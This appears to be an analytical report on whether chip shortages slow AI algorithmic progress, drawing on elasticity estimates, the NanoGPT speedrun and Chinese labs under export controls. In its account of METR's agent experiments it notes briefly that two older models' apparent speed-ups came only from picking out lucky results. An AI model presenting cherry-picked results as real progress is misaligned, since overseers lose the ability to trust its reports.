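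The analysis of these data has two versions. The baseline version measures research compute in FLOP. The frontier-experiments version uses the number of experiments a lab can run at or near the scale of its largest models, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute.

A made-up example shows how the same history can give opposite answers. Suppose that computing becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and that a lab responds by increasing research computing per employee 300-fold. That is a very strong response to price:

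σ = log 300 / log 10 ≈ 2.5

So computing seems to replace people easily. Now suppose that the lab's largest training run grew 1,000-fold over the same years. An experiment at 1% of that scale has become 100 times more expensive relative to wages, and the lab runs 0.3 times as many of them per employee:

σ = log 0.3 / log 0.01 ≈ 0.26

The lab cut these experiments by only 70% after a hundredfold price rise, which suggests that its researchers can't do without them.

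Whitfill and Wu's estimates are 2.58 for the baseline version and −0.10 for the frontier-experiments version. Negative values are impossible in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they also get more near-frontier experiments.

The main problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing. They assumed that it always equals a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development computing as on final training runs. The method uses only changes over time, so a constant error in the ratio would cancel out, but the true ratio may well have changed. The assumption also makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so the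 data can't show what labs do when that number falls. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

As a reason to doubt the baseline version, they note that adding training compute to the analysis changes the estimate, which should not happen if that version were correct. But they calculated research computing as a fixed fraction of training compute, so adding training compute would absorb most of the variation whichever version was right.

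The baseline estimate of 2.58 is also less stable than they suggest when they describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check. A different way of pricing computing lowers it to 0.89, just low enough to make computing and researchers complements rather than substitutes. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.67, so the two could be either. Data from four companies whose wages, staff and computing all grew together can't settle which is right. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still treats experimental compute as a possible bottleneck and leaves a full account to future research.

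### The case for easy substitution

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a shortage of chips need not hold researchers back much. He is answering the sceptics of runaway self-improvement, who use a standard formula for the pace of research Y, with computing K and labour L:

Y = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

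The halves give the two inputs equal weight, which Davidson assumes for simplicity. If ρ is negative, even unlimited labour can speed up research only to a certain point. Economists have estimated a σ of about 0.7 for American manufacturing. If the same value applied to AI research, AI methods could improve at most about six times faster than today without more chips.

A hardware slowdown involves the opposite change, with less computing and the same researchers. The formula can be used for that too:

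| σ | ρ | Unlimited labour, same computing | A tenth of the computing, same labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.61 | no limit | 2.2× slower |
| 1 | 0 | no limit | 3.2× slower |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | up to 32× faster | 3.6× slower |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | up to 5.7× faster | 4.1× slower |
| 0.5 | −1 | up to 2× faster | 5.5× slower |

The third column ranges from twofold to infinity, while the last ranges only from 2.2 to 5.5. The dispute about σ therefore matters a great deal for forecasts of runaway progress but much less here. Even if computing and labour are good substitutes, losing nine tenths of the chips with no extra staff would slow research a lot. In the middle of the table, the weight on computing matters more than σ. If it were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the slowdown at σ = 1 would be 2.5-fold.

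Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research than in manufacturing. Some of them would not help a lab that merely lost chips, such as the point that AI researchers could be much smarter and faster than people. Three of them bear directly on a shortage:

- People adapt their methods. Economists usually find easier substitution over long periods than over a year or two, perhaps because firms redesign their work around whatever they have plenty of.
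- There are many routes to better AI, including extrapolation from small tests and improvements to the software around a finished model. A lab can choose the ones that need the least computing.
- Researchers need experiments, and better algorithms make experiments cheaper. If methods become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability with the same chips.

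One objection to the third point is that only near-frontier experiments matter. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms don't let labs run more of these experiments, because they raise the effective compute of experiments and of the largest training runs by the same factor. A test at 1% of frontier scale still uses 1% as much compute as a frontier run.

Davidson again replies that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen sharply. The number fell because training runs grew much faster over the past decade than the world's supply of AI computing.

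This is good evidence that progress doesn't depend only on near-frontier experiments. But it doesn't show that losing those experiments was harmless, since labs were also hiring quickly and total research computing was rising. Either trend could have made up for the loss, and a hardware slowdown would weaken at least one of these trends. Davidson himself gives only a 10 to 40% chance that AI methods improve 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

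### What researchers say

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. In March 2024 the interviewers asked them to imagine that every colleague had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a person. The researchers expected this 900-fold increase in labour to make progress only about 2 to 20 times faster. Most named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint, and one said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

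The researchers said small experiments are usually limited by the time someone takes to write the code, so losing chips would harm them less than large ones. But small experiments can give misleading results. One researcher gave the example of training with human feedback, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A lab that could train only models of the earlier size might have dropped the idea.

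The five interviewees are a small sample from the interviewers' own professional network, and they were describing a world with far more labour rather than fewer chips. But the distinction matters more as AI takes over coding. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of how fast AI will automate its own development, further improvements in automated coding matter less and less because experimental compute becomes the bottleneck.

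The AI Futures Project's forecasters also estimate the effect of experimental compute directly. Drawing on interviews and surveys of researchers, they assume that ten times more of it gives about 2.5 times more research effort, which is their term for the combined input from people and experiments. As an elasticity that is

log 2.5 / log 10 ≈ 0.40

This is close to the LessWrong commenter's 0.43 and within the range in the table above, where a tenfold cut slowed research by a factor of 2.2 to 5.5. The agreement is only weak support, because both elasticities rest on people's impressions and the table assumes equal weights. With an elasticity of 0.40, halving a lab's experimental compute would reduce its research effort by about 24%.

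Cutting a lab's computing slows its algorithmic progress less than proportionally, partly because the lab can drop its least promising experiments first. One researcher in the Forethought interviews thought a few experiments produce most of the value. If labs could reliably identify those experiments in advance, they could skip many of the others. The interviewees disagreed about how much better labs could get at choosing experiments.

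### How many experiments would a slowdown remove?

How slower hardware progress changes the number of experiments a lab can run depends on what counts as the same experiment. Suppose a lab's research computing has been tripling each year, its largest training run has been growing fivefold, and better algorithms have been cutting the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds. Hardware progress then slows, so research computing grows 1.5× a year and the largest run 2.5×, while algorithms improve at the same rate as before. The table compares the number of experiments the lab can run after three years with the number today.

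| Kind of experiment | No slowdown | With the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of FLOP as today | 27× | 3.4× |
| Same ability as today's test models | 729× | 91× |
| 1% of the lab's largest run | 0.22× | 0.22× |

In the first two rows, the lab can run only one eighth of the experiments it could have run without the slowdown, but still more than it can run today. With an elasticity of 0.40, its research effort would be about 44% of what it would otherwise have been, but about 1.6 times today's level before counting any change in staff. Whether algorithmic progress would then be slower than today depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

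The 91-fold increase also depends on algorithms improving at the old rate. If the slowdown reduced their gain from 3× to 2× a year, the increase would be only 27-fold. The lab would then lose some of the protection against the slowdown that it gets from experiments needing less computing.

The last row shows no loss because the frontier moves more slowly along with the research budget. This is odd, since sceptics use the importance of near-frontier experiments to argue that computing is a bottleneck. If progress depended on the number of such experiments, a slowdown that affected training and research equally would not slow progress, though it could still delay methods that depend on scale.

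If a lab instead suddenly lost 90% of its chips, it could run only a tenth as many tests at 1% of the scale of its largest model. That model already exists, so each test would still take as many FLOP as before, and better algorithms wouldn't reduce that number.

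## The NanoGPT speedrun, where the hardware is fixed

In May 2024, Keller Jordan started the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The model has 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2, and the clock stops when its loss on a fixed sample of web text reaches 3.28. Ecosyste.ms' *RWKV-7*, a catalogue page for one contestant's code, includes the rules as of November 2024. Contestants could not alter the training text or exceed the parameter limit, but they could change almost anything else. In this section, hardware progress means a faster or larger machine for the timed run, so the rules allow none.

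### From 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds

The starting time was 45 minutes. By 28 October 2026, after nearly 100 records, the record was 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster. The table shows some of the largest steps, each compared with the record just before it.

| Date | New record | Main change | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 31.4 min | Newer network components, better tuning | 1.43× |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon, a new optimiser | 1.26× |
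| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 min | More new components, padded token table | 1.47× |
| 6 November 2024 | 8.2 min | Shortcuts between layers | 1.32× |
| 2026 | 39.9 s | A bundle including 8-bit arithmetic and a smaller network | 1.69× |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 s | Hints from a lookup table | 5.95× |

In 2024, training time fell mostly because the model trained on less text. The 45-minute baseline used 10 billion tokens, and a 7.8-minute record that November used 1.7 billion, so the text fell by a factor of 5.9 and the time by a factor of 5.8.

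Later records were mostly small improvements, and none between January 2025 and the 39.9-second record cut the time by more than about 8%. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates for one stretch of 2025, in which changes to the model and its training saved about 19 seconds and pure engineering saved about 9.

The last record uses a different kind of method. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, noticed that the machine's CPUs sat mostly idle during training. He used them to build a table of which tokens tend to follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages that recur only a few times on the web, such as extracts from *Moby-Dick*, the record model has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without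 hints. Most of the benefit comes from ordinary phrases, though.

### How fast is that?

Over the whole contest, the time fell by a factor of about 12 a year, or 5.7 without Brunborg's record. Most estimates for frontier models are lower, around 2.5× to 3.5× a year, although Epoch AI's best guess of 10× is close to the contest's overall rate.

The comparison makes the speedrun's progress look faster than it was, because the 45-minute baseline was essentially GPT-2 with better data and well-tuned code. Contestants could add five years of published improvements in a few months. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post by one of the researchers behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore spreads the gain over 2019 to 2026 and gets 1.61× a year in FLOP, close to what the earlier experiments implied for models of about this size. The post predates the latest records.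 Spreading the current 400-fold speedup over the same seven years gives about 2.4× a year, so one unusual entry can greatly change even a long-run average.

The contest also shows what happened when the easy gains ran out:

| Period | Record at start and end | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to December 2024 | 2,700 s to 214 s | 12.6× | about 70× |
| January 2025 to March 2026 | 214 s to 85.6 s | 2.5× | about 2.1× |
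| March to October 2026 | 85.6 s to 6.7 s | 12.8× | about 60× |

Progress slowed sharply once contestants had used up the known techniques. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, estimated the human labour behind each record and valued it at $150 an hour. A 1% speed-up cost roughly $200 until about January 2025 and about $2,500 afterwards. The cost then stayed near $2,500 while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half, so ideas did not seem to get steadily harder to find over that range. METR doubts this would hold over a wider one.

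The burst in 2026 came almost entirely from the last two records, which together brought a tenfold gain. A curve fitted to the first 80 or so records would not have predicted it.

### The 700-fold figure

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) states that algorithmic progress cut what it takes to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 from 2019 to 2026. The paper defines algorithmic efficiency in terms of training compute, but the footnote with this number is about training time.

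The number refers to time. It matches an estimate by Parker Whitfill, one of the co-authors, of a 707-fold speed-up on fixed hardware. Whitfill separately estimates that the computation needed falls by about 1.6× to 1.7× a year, which comes to only 27- to 41-fold over seven years. The remaining factor of 17 to 26 would have to come from doing the same calculations faster, for example with 16-bit arithmetic. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds a much smaller gain from this, about 1.1-fold within the contest and perhaps 2.25-fold between 2019 and 2024, though it describes the second figure as very uncertain.

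Hans Gundlach estimates that the cost fell about 75-fold, so the 700-fold figure doesn't measure cost either. The 600-fold saving with nanochat includes the effect of cheaper hardware. The 700-fold figure is also out of date as a measure of time, because Whitfill estimated it when the record was still above 80 seconds. A time of 6.7 seconds would raise it above 8,000-fold.

### Muon

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters. For each layer, the adjustments form a matrix made up of directions of change with different strengths. Usually a few directions dominate. The Muon optimiser brings all the directions to about the same strength, so the model also learns from the weak ones.

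Computing this exactly would have been too slow to be useful. Muon instead applies a short formula five times, which has the following effect on the strength s of each direction:

s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A direction that starts at a strength of 0.1 goes to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. One that starts ten times stronger, at 1, finishes at 0.70. The results fall roughly between 0.68 and 1.13 rather than exactly at 1, but Jordan and his collaborators found that this hardly matters. The formula needs only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very well.

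Muon came out of small-scale experiments. The idea of using this kind of repeated formula came from a draft by the theorists Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse. Jordan and his collaborators found the powers and coefficients by trial and error in an earlier speed contest on a small image-recognition task. According to the contest notes on Ecosyste.ms, a model trained with Muon learns about 1.5 times as much from each token as one trained with the standard optimiser, and Muon adds less than 2% to the running time.

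Chinese developers later used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are both far too large for the contest machine. So researchers can use very little hardware to find a method that matters at the frontier. But this may not happen often. METR used an AI model to classify the first 77 records, and among the first 20, Muon was the only one that the model counted as invented in the contest.

### Gains that stay small

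Jordan tested whether the early records carried over to a larger model by applying the recipe of 18 October 2024 to one with 1.5 billion parameters. Training it to match the large version of GPT-2 on a test of common sense cost $233, compared with $576 for the existing replication, a 2.5-fold saving. The same recipe had sped up training of the small model about 3.5-fold. The comparison is loose, since the first figure is based on the cost of reaching a test score and the second on the time to reach a set loss, but it suggests that most, but not all, of the gain remained after a twelvefold increase in model size.

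Jordan agrees that some speedrun methods are unlikely to scale. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* likewise finds slightly larger gains in smaller models, and suggests that some records may be tricks that work only at one scale. One plausible example from Brunborg's list of records saved 0.5 seconds by fitting a limit in the code more tightly to the lengths of documents in the contest's text, which doesn't help anyone training on other text. The lookup table may be a much bigger example. A large model trained on trillions of tokens has already learned many of the phrases that the table supplies, so it would probably gain far less from the table.

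The contest can also reject methods that might help in larger runs. In *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), three Yale students describe their entry, for which they tried several optimisers that keep slow-moving averages of past adjustments. One average stretches over tens of thousands of steps, but the contest run lasted only about 1,500. All the optimisers failed, though the students thought some might still work on longer runs.

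Rival designs have a similar problem, because the speedrun counts only time, so learning equally well per step isn't enough. RWKV-7, an alternative to the standard Transformer, reached the target loss in about 3,200 steps, about as many as the Transformer record at the time. But its developer described an earlier version of the code as inefficient and asked GPU programmers for help.

### What people and AI agents pay for a speed-up

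Human contestants spend little on computing. METR interviewed two of the most prolific, who had each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records and mostly worked on one GPU at a time. They put an average of 24 hours into each of the six records METR asked about. If that average holds for all 25 of their records, their time was worth around $90,000 and computing made up about 7% of the total cost. One said that ideas, not compute, were the bottleneck.

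This is the best evidence from the contest against the experiment argument, but it applies to a model that trains in minutes. It also relies on contestants' memories of how many hours they worked.

AI agents spend their money very differently. In July 2026, METR published a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a human and an agent would achieve the same speed-up. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR gave six models up to about $10,000 each to improve the 85.56-second record, with constant access to 32 GPUs. Experiments took 70 to 90% of the money in most runs.

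| Model | Real speed-up | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 | none | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $2,300 |
| Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $3,300 |

Repeat runs showed that the two older models' apparent progress came only from picking out lucky results. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept finding improvements as their budgets rose into the thousands of dollars, and each doubling of the budget added roughly the same small amount. The contest's maintainer called the agents' work mostly "fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted changes worth about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's.

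The horizons depend heavily on what human effort costs. If people could get a 1% gain for $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120, and at $10,000 it would be $14,400. METR also thinks its set-up encouraged wasteful experiments. Still, if agents take over more of this work and keep testing ideas this way, a shortage of chips would slow them much more than it would have slowed the volunteers.

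Newer agents are much better. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that agents struggled to re-create known records even with hints. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 more recent models on a separate track, where contestants improve the optimiser to train in as few steps as possible. Anthropic's Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record in under nine days, while GPT-5.5 closed 8%. In about 10,000 earlier training runs on that track, Prime Intellect found that agents were very good at tuning and combining methods but had trouble finding new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving.

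### Cheaper attempts and borrowed ideas

The rules fix the machine for the timed run, but they don't limit how many attempts contestants make beforehand or which machines they use for them. The Yale students worked through a couple of dozen variations to gain 0.6 seconds. Because results vary by chance from run to run, they tested promising ideas eight or ten times. Ten runs at 45 minutes take seven and a half hours, while ten runs at 80 seconds take about 13 minutes, not counting preparation. So the number of experiments one machine could run in a day rose more than thirtyfold, only because the methods improved. A lab whose chip supply stopped growing would get some of the same benefit, as long as it could learn what it needed from models of a fixed size.

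Such a lab would find it harder to replace the ideas that came from outside. METR splits the 31-fold gain up to March 2026 into 6.7-fold from techniques that contestants imported directly, 3.0-fold from techniques they adapted and 1.6-fold from their own inventions. On a logarithmic scale, inventions account for only about 14% of the gain. Contestants also benefited from new versions of PyTorch, the software they use to train the model, and from faster attention code that others had written.

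Some of those ideas came from experiments that no contestant could have afforded. Multi-token prediction, which took more compute to develop than any other method in Barnett's catalogue, helped cut the record from 122.2 to 119.3 seconds in late 2025 or early 2026.

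## Chinese labs under chip export controls, 2022 to 2026

The speedrun holds hardware constant, but its model trains in seconds. US export controls are the closest equivalent for companies that build large models. Since 2022 the US government has restricted which AI chips Chinese labs can buy, for military and economic reasons unrelated to how fast AI methods were improving. In this section, hardware progress means growth in the computing power that Chinese labs can use.

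### Four years of controls

In October 2022 the US stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China without a licence. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 that fell just under the limits. *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?* (Swanson and Tobin) reports that the US took about a year to ban the H800, and that Chinese companies stockpiled it in the meantime. The business that became DeepSeek had at least 10,000 A100s by 2021.

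Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was weaker still. The US blocked its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again that July. The shortage was clearest when labs tried to run their models for users. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes slowdowns, usage limits and dropped connections that summer. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, acknowledged that its new Kimi K2 model was very slow.

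Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia's best chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for rentals above roughly 750 H100s, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. That many chips would need about five months to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, which took under two months on DeepSeek's own machines. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some existing suppliers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, so the rule has had little time to affect any model.

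### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-documented case for the scarcity argument. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. An H800 is about as fast as an H100 at the calculations used in AI training, but Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between the eight chips in each machine from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), co-written by DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng, explains how the team fitted the model to this hardware. It says that "policy and regulatory constraints" held the cluster to just over 2,000 chips, although its network could have connected 16,384.

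| Method | What it saves | Work from before the controls | What DeepSeek added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | Memory while serving | Sharing stored data within the attention step | Compressing the data instead |
| Sparse experts | Calculations per token | Mixture-of-experts models | Many small experts, a new way to balance them |
| 8-bit training | Time per calculation, memory | Other low-precision training, early 8-bit trials | Finer scaling, use in a very large model |
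| DualPipe | Time lost to communication | Schedules for splitting training across chips | More overlap between sending and calculating |

When writing text, a language model stores data about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process them all again. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, this store takes about 52 gigabytes in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 7 gigabytes in DeepSeek's V3. V3 uses latent attention, which keeps only a short compressed list of numbers for each token and rebuilds the details from it. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, the same as a standard H100, so any lab serving long conversations has a reason to shrink this store, with or without export controls.

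**Sparse experts.** DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because it sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, called experts. Training takes about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for each token. Some experts may get too many tokens while the chips holding others sit idle. Earlier training methods added a penalty for this imbalance to the training objective, which could make the model worse. DeepSeek instead slightly lowers an expert's selection score when it is overloaded and raises it when it is underused.

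**8-bit training.** Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones can double the speed of arithmetic, but rounding errors build up. In a test reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the error reached nearly 2% when the chip added up 4,096 products. DeepSeek's engineers therefore moved the running total to more precise hardware after every 128 products, and scaled numbers in small groups so that an extreme value would affect only its own group. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) notes that the finest earlier schemes had scaled whole rows. With both changes, the loss stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run.

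**Communication.** The experts are on different machines, so the chips must send each other data. In V3 this took about as long as the calculations. DualPipe avoids most of this delay by sending the data for one batch while the chip works on another. DeepSeek also restricted each token to experts on at most four machines. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) says that DualPipe's two-way schedule, which required two copies of the model's parameters, later turned out to be unnecessary.

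Very few of DeepSeek-V3's methods were a response to the specific changes Nvidia had made to the H800. The clearest case is that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting each layer across chips, because it needs fast links within a machine, which Nvidia had slowed in the H800. Limiting each token to four machines reduces traffic between machines, which was a bottleneck for H100 owners too. Most of V3's methods help with any shortage of computing power, so they are better evidence about the effects of small budgets than about the effects of the H800's limits.

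In a small example of the hardware lottery, Zhao and colleagues also dropped a number format that was more accurate than the usual 8-bit ones because, on their hardware, converting to and from it could increase the time taken by 50 to 100%.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It said this figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. If final runs made up 9.6 to 22.6% of DeepSeek's research computing, as they did at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the total cost of that computing would be about $25 million to $58 million.

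The 8-bit tests show how quickly such costs add up. DeepSeek tried the method on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, training each on about a trillion tokens. A common rule puts training compute at six FLOP for each active parameter and each token. The larger model was similar to DeepSeek-V2, which uses 21 billion parameters per token, so its test took about

6 × 21 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

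The 16-bit comparison run would have taken as many again. Together, the two runs would have used computing equal to nearly 8% of V3's pre-training to check one method at one model size. A lab with far fewer chips could have had the same idea but would have struggled to find out whether it was safe to use.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot in 2026

DeepSeek kept working on efficiency. The same rule gives rough figures for the computing behind its newer models:

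| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3, December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Flash, 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Pro, 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the base version of V4-Flash beats V3.2, the last of the V3 line, on most of DeepSeek's tests. V4-Flash is estimated to have taken less computing than the original V3. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the newest base model roughly matches V4-Pro, which came out months earlier and took more than twice as much computing. This is fast algorithmic progress for a lab short of chips, although DeepSeek ran the tests itself and credits part of the gains to better training data.

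Much of the work went into making models cheaper to serve. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as many calculations per token as V3.2 and 10% as much stored data. V4.1-Flash stores 1/437 as much data per token as DeepSeek's first model. The scarcity of chips has plainly affected the direction of this research, but most of these savings wouldn't appear in a measure of algorithmic progress based on training compute.

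V4 also drops the limit on how many machines a token can reach, which suggests that the limit was a workaround DeepSeek preferred to do without. V4 uses Muon, the optimiser from the NanoGPT speedrun.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that K3 was very near the frontier at release and that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, didn't price it as a cheap substitute. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 24 of K3's 93 layers use a form of DeepSeek's latent attention. The other 69 use a more efficient method whose memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text. So efficient methods spread between Chinese labs, but Moonshot used them in a huge model that still took a lot of chips.

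### Moving to Huawei chips

Chinese labs could also make up for missing Nvidia chips with domestic ones, mainly Huawei's Ascend series. This already works for serving models to users. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, in the state-owned Global Times, reports that DeepSeek runs V4.1-Flash for large numbers of users on Ascend 950 chips.

Training on Huawei chips is harder. In June 2026, the Shenzhen government said that DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model had been post-trained on a cluster of 1,000 older Ascend chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training, which adjusts a model after it has learned from text, took only 0.2% of the GPU-hours for DeepSeek's V3, though the share has probably grown since. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train a whole model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend 950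 chips in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

Liang called domestic chips one of DeepSeek's biggest bets, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training*. The same article cites a Chinese media estimate that a model with 2 trillion parameters would need about 30,000 H100s or H200s, or 60,000 Ascend 910Cs. Switching to domestic chips also requires engineers to rewrite software, so some of the extra effort that a shortage brings goes into replacing tools that Nvidia's customers already have rather than finding better training methods.

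### A lag of about seven months

Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed the best US models by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. This average can be compared with the lag expected if Chinese labs had equally good methods but less computing power.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests a gap in computing of about tenfold. Suppose the leading labs' training compute grows fivefold a year and their methods improve tenfold, so their effective compute grows fiftyfold. A lab with equally good methods and a tenth of the computing would then trail by

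log 10 / log 50 ≈ 0.59 years, or 7 months

The expected lag matches the measured lag partly by luck, since it would be 12 months if methods improved twofold a year and 5 months if they improved fiftyfold. But the measured lag is well inside that range, so it is not evidence that scarcity has made Chinese methods much better than American ones, or that having fewer experiments has made them much worse.

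More recent estimates vary. *DeepSeek-V4* puts its own model three to six months behind on reasoning. A November 2026 Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites a gap of six to seven months for a model from Z.ai (Zhipu AI) and suggests the lag could now reach nine. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model on one widely used index, scored 47 against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Recent changes to the index's tests had hurt Chinese models, so part of that gap may not reflect a real change in the lag.

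### Are Chinese methods more efficient?

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued in testimony to a US House committee that Chinese labs turned to algorithms and engineering because they lacked chips and money. Epoch AI accepts that scarcity encourages efficiency, and also risky new ideas, since a failed attempt wastes less when the training run is small. But it doubts that labs with few chips innovate faster, because richer labs can run more experiments, pay higher salaries and gain more from methods that depend on scale. Transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

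Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) offer the most direct comparison in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* For 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they related each model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning to its training compute, release period and developer. The developer's effect can be converted into a compute factor, which is how many times more efficiently that developer used compute than a typical small developer.

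| Developer | Country | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | 2.3× |
| Meta | US | 4.8× |
| Google | US | 6.2× |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | China | 7.0× |
| Anthropic | US | 8.7× |
| OpenAI | US | 10.5× |
| 01.AI | China | 23× |
| Microsoft | US | about 60× |

The table has no clear national pattern. DeepSeek, the lab best known for efficiency, comes last, but that result is fragile. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, DeepSeek matches Google and is about seven times as efficient as Meta, while OpenAI is about four times as efficient as DeepSeek. The training compute of the closed US models is partly guesswork, and the study leaves out reasoning models such as R1, which made DeepSeek famous.

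Microsoft's high factor shows that the method can overstate efficiency. The company's small Phi models were trained largely on synthetic text, and the method doesn't count the computing behind the models that generated it. A Chinese model trained on an American model's output would look efficient for the same reason.

Epoch AI's data allow a narrower comparison of three open models from the summer of 2025. The scores combine many tests.

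| Model | Developer | Training compute | Score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 139.6 | 135–143 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 138.5 | 135–143 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 145.3 | 142–148 |

DeepSeek's model performed about as well as OpenAI's gpt-oss with a quarter less compute, and Alibaba's performed better with the same amount. This is the best numerical evidence that Chinese labs use compute efficiently, but OpenAI released gpt-oss for free and may have kept its best methods for the models it sells.

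*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) uses a larger sample of 1,981 open models from the two countries and compares those of similar size. But size doesn't reflect how much text a model was trained on, so a small model can do well because its developer used more computing to train it.

Mertens and colleagues also find that computing power explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. They conclude that developers without enough computing power are likely to fall behind at the frontier, however efficient their smaller models are.

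### Delayed models

People at Chinese labs describe the chip shortage as a serious limit. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said that the gap with the US may be widening. Liang told investors that the move to domestic chips must succeed. These statements fit the experiment argument, but a founder who wants more money or looser rules has a reason to blame the shortage.

Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, with Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The Business Times cites a person familiar with the company as saying that Moonshot expects the gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing, because chips available in China could not replace it. Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027.

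The anonymous forecast concerns model releases after a complete chip cut-off, rather than research methods. If Moonshot had half as many chips, a training run of the same size would take twice as long even if the company's research continued at full speed. The forecast is therefore good evidence that a chip shortage would delay Chinese models, but much weaker evidence that it would slow algorithmic progress.

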